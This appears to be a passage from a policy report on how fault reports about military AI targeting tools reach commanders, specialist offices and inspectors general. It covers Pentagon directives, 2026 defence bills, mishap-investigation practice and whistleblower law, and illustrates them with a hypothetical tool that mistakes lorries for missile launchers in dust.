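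Directive 3000.09 requires a new review of an autonomous weapon only when there is a change in its algorithm, mission, environment, targets or the countermeasures it faces. A malfunction in exactly the conditions the reviewers approved therefore does not trigger a new review, although the repair could, because it alters the algorithm.

A commander could close part of this gap immediately, without a new law, by adding a line to the list. "Two or more lorries marked as launchers in one week" would cover the dust fault. But the commander can write that line only after learning that the tool makes this mistake, and it would apply only to the commander's own headquarters. Many AI faults can't be listed in advance because nobody has thought of them yet.

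### Proposals before Congress

Several bills from 2026 would change who is responsible for AI in the chain of command, but they do less to define what a subordinate must report.

The most direct provision is in S. 4656, Senator Gillibrand's bill, which would require procedures for elevating cases of uncertainty and anomalous outputs "for further human review". The procedures are part of a requirement that each high-consequence use of AI have an identified human decision-maker, or a chain of them. That person would also need authority to pause the system, training in how it fails and, as far as is technically feasible, access to the basis for its important outputs.

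The bill's wording assigns these procedures to the decision-maker. An analyst outside the accountable chain has no explicit duty or right to use them. The bill also does not specify who would carry out the "further human review", which could be done by the next commander, a technical office or a colleague. A sensible department would write procedures that start with the analyst, and nothing in the bill prevents this.

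Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. The bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements involving a covered weapon, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. Within 90 days, the secretary would have to issue rules giving these operations the same command hierarchy as operations without AI.

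The bill is attractive because an officer could not blame the machine, but it is hard to work out which officer would be responsible. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. Read literally, that is often a four-star general or admiral, since the combatant commander has authority over every weapon in the region. Because of the word "or", two officers could also fit the definition, one in the operational line and one in the administrative line. The drafters may have meant the senior officer directly in charge of the weapon, which would make more sense, but they did not word the bill that way.

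The literal reading is the worst one for reporting because it puts the most commanders between the operator and the accountable person. A four-star officer also could not personally consider each engagement in a campaign like the one against Iran, with some 340 targets a day, so in practice the officer would be accountable for whole classes of strikes. The same part of the bill requires records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, which would help a later inquiry. It also requires continuous monitoring to find changes that call for more testing or legal review, but it does not set out how an operator's doubts would reach the designated commander.

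Section 4 of the HALO Act would put the Pentagon's senior reviews into law, keeping much the same officials, exemptions and conditions for a new review as Directive 3000.09. Unlike the directive, it would require a full review of normally exempt human-supervised defences if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets. Separate software that only gives humans a list of targets would probably still fall outside the bill, because it is not a weapon system.

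Section 1513 of the House draft would address that omission by requiring the secretary, within a year of enactment, to revise Directive 3000.09 and other policies to govern AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Its examples include planning, target development, choosing munitions and recommending engagements, which closely match what Maven does. The new policies would have to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequence, and set requirements for approval, override, traceability and periodic review.

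Under section 1513, an analyst could in principle look up the launcher tool's approved uses and see that they do not include use in dust. The department would also have to report to Congress twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

But the draft does not list reporting by users among the required contents. It mentions notifications only for systems in conditional or temporary use. The committee's summary refers to "rapid revalidation" after changes to software, models and data, while the legal text would require procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after such changes. These are different aims. After the dust update, an analyst would want somebody to check the tool again, but a policy could meet the legal text just by getting the update out faster. Congress could still change or drop both this section and the reporting programme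 in the same bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own draft of the defence bill on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would put the review process into law, require systems to keep records of target selection, and create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

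As introduced, the Coons-Reed bill gives the main review to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who only has to consult the vice chairman before fielding. Each verification lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". A supplier could plausibly argue that the updated launcher tool was substantially similar to the version before it. The bill does limit this by requiring monitoring for changes in environment, data and use.

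Its risk level for a weapon depends on the danger to human life if the system fails. Other AI gets the higher level if it uses data under privacy law or if a failure would "severely affect" its designated mission. A tool that finds nearly every launcher but occasionally mistakes a lorry for one still largely performs its mission, so it might get the lower level despite the danger to lorry drivers.

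### Britain and Australia

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), requires the main parts of the defence ministry to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee the use of AI in their own organisations. Greater risks need approval at a higher level, and the most serious go to ministers. For decision-support systems, the American directives neither require a named senior person in each organisation nor define when politicians become involved.

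It is mostly a way of judging projects, though. The people running a project rate its risk, and the rating determines who must accept that risk. A British analyst who saw false launchers would still report them to a superior first. The matter would reach a minister only if somebody recognised that the original rating was too low and raised it. The process works for a risk that someone can foresee at the start, but it is less certain to work for a fault introduced by an update two years later.

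The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) are broader than Directive 3000.09. They apply to all AI that the department and the armed forces use, in combat and in offices, from research to disposal. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, follows its own framework. Every AI-enabled function must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for its decisions and outcomes and who cannot pass that accountability to a machine.

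The Accountable Officer changes as the system moves from purchase into service, and the department must document each transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record the system's risks and limitations and explain them to the successor. Accountable Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command but remain accountable. They must also "monitor, address and report on" how the department detects and corrects unintended bias and harm.

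This would help with the dust fault if the official who bought the tool knew about it, because the warning would have to be passed on with the tool. If the fault appeared later, an operator could trace the delegations back to the Accountable Officer. The settings give examples of suitable officials, such as capability managers and design authorities, who are more likely than a brigade commander to be able to get software changed. They do not set a threshold or deadline for escalation, or specify to whom the Accountable Officer reports, though a frightened or busy subordinate needs these details. Internal procedures may cover some of this.

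### The argument that the command route is enough

Many officers would consider most of these additions unnecessary. They would argue that the commander is legally responsible for what the unit does and so must know of a danger first, since otherwise people who will not answer for the result end up making the decisions. They would also argue that only the commander can stop the mission, so a warning sent anywhere else protects nobody. On this view, every report should go to the commander, who decides what happens to it.

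Current American policy leans towards reporting through commanders. NSPM-11 makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable at every level for lawful use of AI and respect for civil liberties. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. There are also practical reasons for this approach. The commander knows things that a distant office does not, such as that the camera had a dirty lens all week, and a single line of authority spares troops from contradictory instructions in battle.

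The argument works quite well when the fault is local. Suppose the brigade's own staff lowered the tool's confidence setting to get more targets, and lorries began to appear among them. The cause, the people who know about it and the remedy are all in the brigade. The commander can have the setting restored within the hour, and telling anyone else is a courtesy.

Now suppose the fault began with a contractor the brigade commander has never heard of. The contractor, who labels training images, left out a batch of dusty ones because they were hard to label. The supplier retrained the model without them, and the programme office sent the update overnight to all 40 units that use the tool.

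**The commander is legally responsible** for the strike, and has to justify the attack if the brigade hits a lorry. But the commander did not order the update, could not inspect it and may not have known of it, so is not responsible for it in any useful sense. Forty commanders are each responsible for how their own unit uses the tool, and the only person with command authority over all of them may be the secretary of defense. Each commander therefore needs to hear about the fault, and telling one of them may not be enough.

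Responsibility also depends partly on knowledge. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is answerable for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to act. The duty to take feasible precautions also depends on what the commander knows. Relying on the tool in a dust storm looks reasonable until someone reports the lorries, and reckless after that. A report therefore increases the commander's legal exposure. The "should have known" standard is meant to prevent deliberate ignorance, but it is hard to apply to a flaw in a model that no one at the headquarters could have examined. If a commander has sole control over a report, the person deciding what happens to it has a reason to wish it had not been made.

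When a strike is due in ten minutes, the responsible person must know first, so the analyst should interrupt the commander and nobody else. With the remote fault, however, other people may know before the commander does. The contractor knows about the missing images, and the supplier's engineers may see in their own tests that accuracy falls in dust. NSPM-11 requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the government depends on without federal knowledge and approval. Someone in the programme office may therefore have a description of the change, possibly without anyone in the Gulf having read it.

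People also tend to treat the premise that the commander should be told first as if it meant that only the commander should be told. Nothing is lost if the programme office receives the analyst's report an hour after the commander does. A defender of the command route could reply that early reports are often wrong, and that an outside office might withdraw a valuable tool because of one unit's dirty lens. That risk is real, but the commander can reduce it by adding a note about the lens, which doesn't require a veto over the report.

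It is roughly true that only the commander can stop the mission, although superiors can stop it too, and an analyst can stop a particular strike by refusing to pass on a target. But the commander cannot remove the fault from other units. If the brigade commander stops using the tool, one unit is safe and 39 still have the bad update. The programme office can withdraw the update for everyone, but it cannot call off a strike. Protecting people both in the Gulf and elsewhere therefore takes a decision from each office, and the argument for reporting through commanders provides only for the commander's.

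The command route could carry the report to someone with authority over both, but it is slow. In the example, the report is handed over six times after it leaves the analyst: to the section head, the brigade, the division, the land commander, the combatant commander and the secretary of defense. If each person takes twelve hours to read it, ask a question and pass it on, which is fairly quick for a matter that looks minor, the process takes three days. At the pace of the Iran campaign, American forces would strike about 1,000 targets in that time, though only some of those strikes would involve the launcher tool. Each person also has to agree that four lorries are worth the next person's attention.

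The argument is therefore right that the commander must always receive the report, but others need it too. The analyst cannot tell local faults from remote ones, because a lowered confidence setting and a bad update put the same lorries on the screen. A rule that copied only remote faults to the programme office would therefore not work. The workable rule is to tell the commander at once and send a copy outside the unit every time, accepting that some copies will concern local faults such as dirty lenses.

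## Reporting through safety and AI specialists

Outside the unit, a copy of the analyst's report is most useful if it reaches people who understand the software and hear from all 40 units that use it. A person using the specialist route reports to a safety, testing, cyber or AI office outside their own chain of command. Such an office normally cannot call off a strike, but its staff can compare reports from units that have no contact with each other. They are also more likely than a brigade's intelligence section to know whether a bad update or a dirty lens caused four false launchers.

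The US armed forces have long used specialists to deal with aircraft accidents and, more recently, flaws in computer networks. They have no equivalent for AI. The House defence bill would create one for the Pentagon, modelled partly on the systems for accidents and network flaws.

### Why crashes and cyber flaws go to specialists

When a helicopter crashes, a board of trained investigators looks for the cause instead of the squadron commander. The cause may be a crack that only a metallurgist would recognise. The commander may also have approved the flight or pressed the mechanics to hurry, and so have an interest in what the investigation finds. Because other squadrons may be flying helicopters with the same crack, the board sends its findings to the service's safety centre, which keeps records for every unit.

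Cyber flaws go to specialists because every copy of a program has the same flaw, and an attacker needs to find only one unrepaired copy. The report also has to stay confidential until the repair is out, because a description of the flaw would help attackers. In 2016 the Pentagon began inviting outside hackers to report flaws in its public systems to a single office, which had received more than 50,000 reports by 2024.

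AI faults share features with both cyber flaws and crashes. The lorry fault is in every copy of the launcher-finding tool, as a cyber flaw would be, but it is more like a crash in that it appears only in certain weather and does harm only if people act on it. Specialists in AI security also want better reporting. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked information and incident sharing second among all priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They were considering companies and governments in general, so the ranking is only loosely relevant to a military headquarters.

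### How mishap reporting works

The Pentagon calls accidents "mishaps", and its Instruction 6055.07 classifies them by the harm they cause. The table lists the main classes, with the cost thresholds that took effect in October 2019.

| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
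| C | $60,000 to $600,000 | Injury that causes time off work |
| D | $25,000 to $60,000 | Lesser injury that still needs recording |

A mishap's class depends on its damage or its injuries, whichever puts it in the higher class. A full investigation board examines a Class A mishap, while a local safety officer may deal with a Class D mishap in a short report.

These classes suit helicopters better than software. The rule about destroyed aircraft does not apply to drones in the three lightest of the Pentagon's five size groups, so those losses are classed by cost. If a navigation error destroys a $40,000 drone, that is a Class D mishap, even if ten thousand other drones run the same software. Four lorries on a target list are not a mishap, because nothing has been damaged. Units can file hazard reports about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but few analysts would think to tell the safety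 officer that a target list looks wrong. Even a strike on one of the lorries would normally lead to a civilian-harm assessment or a law-of-war inquiry rather than a safety investigation.

The services' investigations are a more useful model than the classes. A serious aircraft mishap usually leads to two inquiries. In the safety investigation, investigators look only for ways to prevent another crash. A separate legal inquiry, which the Air Force calls an accident investigation board, collects evidence that the service can use for discipline, legal claims and a public account. The safety investigators hand over the wreckage, flight data and other facts but withhold witnesses' confidential statements and their own conclusions, so the legal board has to interview the witnesses again.

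Safety privilege protects information that safety investigators keep. They may promise a witness that the service will use a statement only to prevent mishaps, never to punish the witness or determine who is financially liable. They can make the same promise to contractors, which matters for AI because the supplier often knows the most about the system. The services do not offer this promise in every kind of investigation. It is most common in investigations involving aircraft and other complex systems.

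The courts have upheld the privilege. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), an injured pilot had sued the companies responsible for his ejection equipment, and the companies used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements from the Air Force's safety inquiry. The Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold the statements.

The privilege covers statements but not the underlying facts. If a mechanic tells a safety investigator about skipping an inspection, the service cannot use that admission to punish the mechanic. But if the legal board finds a blank line in the maintenance log, it can use the log. An AI version could work the same way. Both inquiries could see the software's records, but only the safety investigators could see the analyst's account of a hurried check.

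Under this arrangement, relatives of a dead crew may never see the conclusions of the investigators who learned most about the crash, and two inquiries need more people than one. Its defenders reply that witnesses would say much less without the promise, so there would be less to publish anyway.

### The effect on reporting rates

Nobody has reliably measured how much safety privilege increases reporting in the US armed forces. Units report a crashed helicopter whether or not anyone promises confidentiality. The privilege mainly affects how frankly witnesses speak afterwards, and nobody can count the admissions they would otherwise have withheld.

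Civil aviation offers better evidence, because near misses there can stay hidden. In 2001 Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own errors confidentially and without punishment. Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Confidentiality can't explain the whole increase, because the same law made reporting compulsory. The new system probably also took in minor events that controllers had never reported before.

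The Danish case is still the closest guide for AI. An air traffic controller who lets two aircraft get too close can often keep quiet about it, and so can an analyst who nearly told others that a lorry was a launcher. Denmark required people to report and protected those who did, and the combination seems to have worked.

More reports help only if someone can compare them. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the military safety centres for not collecting aviation mishap data in a standard form, even though they had been counting crashes for decades. A new AI office would start with less agreement about what to record than those centres had.

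### The lorry fault in the proposed AI programme

The AI reporting programme was section 1501 of the subcommittee's draft in May and became section 1502 in the version that the Armed Services Committee reported to the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 June. The committee kept the basic design but widened it a little. The programme now also aims to find failures that arise from "human-machine teaming", and its definition of an incident now includes a system that ignores an operator's command to disengage.

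The secretary of defense would designate one official to run the programme. The analyst in the Gulf, for example, could tell the commander about the four lorries and also send a report to this official. The official's staff would have to put reports into a standard form and look for trends.

On the figures used earlier, each of the 40 units would normally see a lorry marked as a launcher about once in ten weeks, so the official would expect about four such reports a week in total. The dusty unit adds four more. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about one week in twenty, so the total would hardly stand out. But a single unit among the 40 would produce four or more in the same week by chance only about once in 125 years. The official could see this only if every report named the unit and units also logged these errors in ordinary weeks.

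The official's staff would then need to know what the four cases had in common. The bill calls for a mechanism to give timely access to "relevant logs, system data, and model information". The logs might show that all four lorries appeared in dust and after the update, and the supplier could confirm what had changed in the model. However, the bill does not require anyone to keep logs for any length of time. If the tool overwrites its images after 48 hours, staff who request them on the third day will be too late to see them.

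Next, the official would sort the report according to whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. A dirty lens is clearly local. The bad update looks programme-level, because one programme office manages the tool and can withdraw the update. But the official could also reasonably call it department-wide, because the tool has users in several regions and the bill has no criteria for choosing between the levels.

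The choice matters a great deal because the duties differ:

- **For a local matter**, the bill requires no further action from the official, apart from including it in trends and annual figures.
- **For a programme-level matter**, the official coordinates whatever responses the secretary considers appropriate, such as repairs, new tests or limits on use.
- **For a department-wide matter**, the official must also require a written corrective action plan, and validation before the system stays in operational use.

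If the official treats the lorry fault as a programme-level matter, nobody has to write a plan or check the repair, though the programme office might do both anyway. But a fault in a tool that recommends targets to 40 units would also avoid the bill's strictest requirements if a single office manages the tool. It would be better to base those requirements on the possible harm as well as on how many programmes have to respond.

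Even under the strict requirements, the validation has to show only that the plan's measures, "if any", "have been implemented", not that they worked. A supplier could retrain the model with some dusty images, and the official could confirm the retraining even if the tool still mistook lorries for launchers.

A proper check would also have to be large enough. In the example, the faulty tool wrongly marks a lorry in about 2 per cent of its recommendations in dust. A test of 50 of these would show no mistakes about 35 per cent of the time, even if the supplier had repaired nothing. With 200, that chance falls below 2 per cent. The bill leaves the size and conditions of any test to the department, though Congress told the Pentagon in last year's defence act to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. That framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028,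 according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). An official who started work before then might have no common standard to use.

Commanders could fairly object to the rule that validation must come before continued use. In a campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day, withdrawing a tool for a week could also lead to deaths, and the section contains no exception for urgent military need. The official could limit the harm by restricting the tool only in dusty conditions or by returning units to the previous version. But without an exception, the official will be under pressure to classify serious faults as programme-level.

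Finally, the bill would require the department to include the lorries in an annual report to the congressional defence committees from 2027 to 2031. It would cover the number of reports in each category, the main trends, the corrective actions and any recommended changes to policy. The June text added a requirement for a fuller account of each incident that kills or injures a member of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force, including its cause and what the department did about it.

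This addition would not cover the lorry driver, allied soldiers or the Pentagon's own civilian staff, because the detailed account is for American service members. If an aircraft hit the lorry, the driver's death could appear only as one more incident in the totals. Congress could therefore learn very little about AI that harms the people American forces are supposed to avoid hitting.

### What the bill leaves open

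Under the bill, the secretary must "require prompt reporting", but the bill does not specify who must report. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors may use a protected process but are not required to. The secretary could place the duty on every user, on unit commanders or only on programme offices. Programme offices would be the easiest to supervise, but in the lorry case the programme office might not learn of the problem until somebody in the Gulf reported it. A duty on everyone, like the one in the law-of-war directive, would fit the problem better.

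It would also create a lot of paperwork, unless units simply logged routine errors and wrote full reports only for new ones. The launcher tool alone makes about 80 errors a week, and at half an hour per report, writing them all up would take one person a full working week.

The law firm Wiley raised a different worry in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, which is that suppliers may be slower to share unfinished models with the government if every weakness in them becomes reportable. That could well happen, particularly as the programme covers development and testing as well as use. The department could reduce the problem by asking for less detail about models that no unit has received yet.

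The June text also doesn't define "prompt", which could mean an hour or a month, so it sets no specific deadline for reporting an AI system that mistakes civilians for targets. Defence contractors have 72 hours to report cyber incidents that affect sensitive military information. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments to the defence bill, includes one that sets a similar 72-hour limit for certain contractors that discover Chinese-made hardware or software in their networks. The House adopted that amendment by voice vote, so members were willing to set a specific deadline for reporting Chinese components.

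A reporting deadline is harder to apply to an AI fault than to a discovery with a definite time, such as a contractor finding a Chinese router, because nobody can say exactly when a few odd recommendations amount to a fault. The deadline could run from when a person first suspects a pattern, with one day to report anything that might affect a strike and longer for everything else.

The bill's most important omission is probably a requirement that the official be independent of the people who field AI. It asks only for "an appropriate official". The obvious candidate is the head of the Super Intelligence Office, formerly the CDAO, which has the engineers and knows the suppliers. But section 1523 of the same bill would require this office to put new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, measure how long deployment takes, and report its progress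 to Congress every year. An official with both jobs would have to decide whether to restrict a model while answering to Congress for how quickly it went into service.

Hegseth, who leads the department, wrote in his AI strategy memo of January 2026 that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). An official who shared that view might still handle reports honestly, but would have a reason to give reports lower priority.

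A reasonable objection to an independent office is that it may lack the access and expertise to understand a model, and would then have to wait for the AI office to explain it. Aviation safety investigators handle this by drawing on the manufacturer's engineers without putting the manufacturer in charge. The Pentagon also has a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who judges weapons separately from the offices that develop them and reports to both the secretary and Congress. A similar position would suit the AI programme, but it would need enough staff to be independent in practice. Hegseth cut the test director's office by about half in May 2025, to 46 people.

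The programme might have the same trouble, because section 1502 provides no staff or money. Basumallik and colleagues write that the AI Futures Steering Committee, which last year's defence act created to prepare the department for advanced AI, also had no dedicated staff or budget. At the end of June 2026 there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. The House seems to have similar doubts about older safety work, because another amendment on the Cloakroom's list would make the Army report whether its units have enough people to run their safety programmes for tactical vehicles.

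### How far the programme has got

The House has very probably approved the programme, judging by the official catalogue entry for the passed bill, but it is not yet law. The Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, and the full House passed it by 216 to 212 on 22 July. FOX 9's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026) attributed the Democratic opposition to the bill's cost, the war with Iran and a provision on cooperation with Israel, so the close vote is weak evidence about support for AI reporting.

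The Senate was slower. Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026) quoted the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, calling the July vote "just a single step in a long process". But Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on AI incident and vulnerability reporting in both chambers' drafts, which improves the chances that some version survives. That version might be closer to the Senate committee's repository of failures and near misses than to the House's single official.

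Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House committee released a 4,110-page final text on 8 December. But the Senate wanted to combine the defence bill with many other measures, including one to keep the government funded.

The House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the text dated 8 December, keeps one of the other House provisions, a pilot programme on data security for AI systems. A second pilot, on proving that a human authorised a consequential action, no longer appears in the research title, where the June text had it, although negotiators may have moved it. Negotiators removed measures to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely, according to sources cited in Zengerle's *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (2026).

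Whether the AI programme remains in the enacted law is unconfirmed. The bill's numbering has already changed once, so the best way to find the programme is to look for a new section 2224b of title 10.

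## Protected reports that go around a superior

Sending a copy to a specialist office may not help if the analyst's own superior caused the problem. Suppose the head of the brigade's intelligence section lowered the launcher tool's confidence setting to get more targets, and has now told the analysts to stop logging the lorries they remove. The brigade commander could easily correct this, but the analyst's report goes first to the section head, who has a reason to keep it quiet and also writes the analyst's evaluation.

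An analyst who has to go around a superior may need to make a protected disclosure, a report for which a law or rule forbids retaliation. Several American laws provide this protection, but Congress wrote them with fraud, waste and abuse in mind. How well they cover a concern about software depends on who reports it, to whom and how they describe it.

### Four different acts

People often confuse protected disclosure with three other things the analyst might do. The first is reporting to a superior, which is ordinary duty. For example, the analyst, a sergeant, might tell the section head that the new setting picks out lorries, or skip a level and tell the brigade commander. The law sometimes protects these reports too, so a protected disclosure does not always go around a superior.

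If a sergeant tells an inspector general that the section head has ordered analysts to hide errors, that is a protected disclosure. It doesn't change who is in charge, and the sergeant must still follow lawful orders while the inspector general investigates.

Refusing an order is riskier than making a protected report. Military courts presume that orders are lawful, and disobeying a lawful one is a crime. A soldier must refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as one to attack a lorry known to be civilian. But a sergeant who only suspects that the target is a civilian lorry could face a court-martial for refusing, and having told an inspector general about the AI tool would be no defence. Civilian employees have somewhat more protection, because the law bars reprisals against them for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. The watchdog group POGO (2026) asked Congress in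 February to clarify how the armed forces handle allegedly unlawful orders.

Leaking means giving protected information to someone with no right to receive it. If the sergeant sends a classified picture of the target list to a journalist, prosecutors can charge the sergeant under the Espionage Act or military law, and good intentions are not a defence. An earlier report to the inspector general would still be protected, but that protection would not cover the leak.

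### Who may report what, and to whom

The main law for service members is section 1034 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions*. It bars anyone from restricting a service member's lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general, or from retaliating for them. This part of the law covers communications on any subject. A sergeant can write to a senator to complain that the launcher tool is slow and badly laid out, and a commander who blocks the sergeant's promotion because of the letter has broken the law.

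Section 1034 also protects reports to the chain of command, to military auditors and investigators, and to anyone else whom the department's rules designate. For these recipients the subject does matter. The member must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following, or of a threat of serious violence:

- a breach of a law or regulation;
- gross mismanagement or a gross waste of funds;
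- an abuse of authority;
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The member can be honestly mistaken, can have a selfish motive and can be reporting as part of the job without losing the protection.

It is not clear that the law protects reports to a programme office or to the Super Intelligence Office. The sergeant therefore has surer protection when writing to a senator than when writing to the people who can repair the tool. The secretary of defense could change this without Congress by issuing a regulation that designates an AI office as a recipient of protected reports.

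A different law, section 2302 of title 5, covers most of the Pentagon's civilian employees. It deals with much the same subjects but sets few limits on who may receive unclassified information, so an employee may take a concern to a newspaper. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut missions. His agency's regulations prohibited the disclosure, but the court held that an agency's regulation could not remove the law's protection. Section 2302 excludes several intelligence agencies, including the one that analyses satellite images for the armed forces. Their staff are covered by a separate law, which lists fewer people who may receive their reports.

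The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* provision, section 4701 of title 10, bars contractors and subcontractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise discriminating against employees who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing. The employee must reasonably believe that the information shows gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, gross waste of Pentagon money, an abuse of authority or breach of law connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The permitted recipients include members of Congress, inspectors general, the GAO, the officials who manage the contract, and company staff responsible for handling misconduct. They do not include journalists and may not include ordinary line managers.

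An employee who suffers reprisal has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general and can sue the employer if the department denies a remedy or takes too long. The law would cover an engineer at the launcher tool's supplier or someone at the subcontractor that labels its training images. It excludes work done for intelligence agencies, which could affect people working on tools that use intelligence data.

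Britain's whistleblowing statute excludes members of the armed forces, who have to rely on the defence ministry's internal policies. Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act covers its own service members. It protects reports of certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as conduct that unreasonably endangers someone's health or safety, but not mere disagreement with government policy.

### Passing on classified facts

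None of the American laws entitles a person to share classified information with someone who isn't authorised to receive it. The recipient needs authorised access and a reason to know, and the information has to be shared over an approved network or in a secure room. The Pentagon inspector general's hotline accepts classified complaints over the department's secure networks, which is probably the simplest route for an analyst in the Gulf.

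Legal protection can depend on which channel the sergeant uses. Section 1034 does not cover unlawful communications, so sending a senator a classified image by ordinary email could lead to prosecution. Sending the senator's office an unclassified request for a secure meeting would be much safer.

A 1998 law lets staff and contractors of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies report an "urgent concern" to Congress. They first take it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the head of the organisation has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the person who raised it may contact the committees directly, after giving notice and getting instructions on how to do so securely.

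An urgent concern can be a serious deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. The term would probably cover a tool that mistakes lorries for launchers, but not an objection to using AI for targeting at all.

A superior who wants to retaliate can also try to get the analyst's security clearance suspended. An analyst without a clearance cannot do the job, and courts are very reluctant to review clearance decisions. Presidential Policy Directive 19, from 2012, prohibits using clearance decisions as reprisals. *Defense Policy Bill Should Enhance Accountability and Reduce Costs*, a POGO letter about an earlier defence bill, argued that whistleblowers carried an unfair burden of proof in such cases. It also objected that a proposed new process left out revocations lasting less than a year, a loophole agencies had repeatedly used.

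### Concerns that allege no breach of law

Many concerns about AI involve no allegation that anyone broke a law. The table is a rough reading of how the statutes would treat four reports that contain no classified information. It does not cover the exceptions for intelligence work.

| What the person reports | Service member tells a commander | Service member tells an inspector general | Supplier's employee tells an inspector general |
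|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier faked the test results for the update | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The tool marks lorries as launchers in dust | Arguable, as a danger to public safety | Protected | Arguable, as a danger to public safety |
| Nobody tested the update in dust | Doubtful, unless a rule required the test | Protected | Doubtful, unless the contract or a rule required the test |
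| Analysts now spend ten seconds on each recommendation instead of two minutes | Probably unprotected | Protected | Probably unprotected |

The arguable cases depend on the words "substantial and specific". In cases about civilian employees, courts look at how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Four lorries in two days is fairly specific, and the harm would be death. A worry that analysts have begun to trust the tool too much is harder to fit within those words, because nobody can say whether or when a wrong strike will follow. It is also uncertain whether "public" safety includes the safety of foreign civilians in a war zone.

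The third row shows that protection widens as more requirements become binding regulations. If a binding regulation requires a new test after each update, skipping the test violates the regulation, and a person who reasonably reports it is protected. If the requirement appears only in a strategy memo or a slide presentation, the same report may not be protected. Section 1513 of the House draft does not mention whistleblowers, but it would require policies on targeting software. Those policies could protect more people who speak up, but only if the department made them binding.

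Service members who have a concern but no breach to allege should therefore go to an inspector general or a member of Congress. A supplier's employee has no such option, because section 4701 protects only reports on certain subjects, whoever receives them. This gap is serious because the supplier's engineers may be the first to see that the tool becomes less accurate in dust.

### How reprisal complaints turn out

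*About the DoW Office of Inspector General* lists whistleblower retaliation among the matters that the Department of War Office of Inspector General investigates. The office can subpoena documents and testimony. Each service also has its own inspectors general, who handle many of the military cases.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers*, investigators uphold a complaint under section 1034 only if four conditions are met. The member must have made or prepared a protected communication, or someone must have thought so. Someone must have taken or threatened an unfavourable personnel action, or withheld a favourable one. The person responsible must have known or suspected that the member had made the communication. Finally, that person would not have done the same without it.

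The fourth question is usually the hardest, because the superior keeps most of the records. A section head who wants to punish the sergeant can start recording every late arrival. Six months later the file seems to justify a poor evaluation, and investigators have to work out whether the sergeant would have received the same one after saying nothing.

Inspectors general close most reprisal complaints without a full investigation, and they uphold only a small minority of those they investigate. As a hypothetical example, if they investigated one complaint in five and upheld one in seven of those, about 3 complainants in 100 would succeed. A low success rate could mean that most complaints are weak, that reprisal is hard to prove, or both, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

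In 2015 the GAO found that military reprisal investigations closed in fiscal years 2013 and 2014 had taken 526 days on average, nearly three times the required 180 days. Promotion boards typically meet once a year, so with an investigation of that length, about 17 months, at least one board would meet before an officer who had received a retaliatory evaluation learned the result. These figures are old, and the inspector general has since changed its procedures.

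If investigators uphold the complaint, the service can discipline the superior, and the member can ask a board to correct the military record. A correction can restore a promotion, but it cannot replace a year of experience in a command that went to somebody else. Retaliation is also a military offence under *Title 10, §932* of the U.S. Code if the person meant to retaliate or to discourage a report.

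### Changes to inspector general procedures since September 2025

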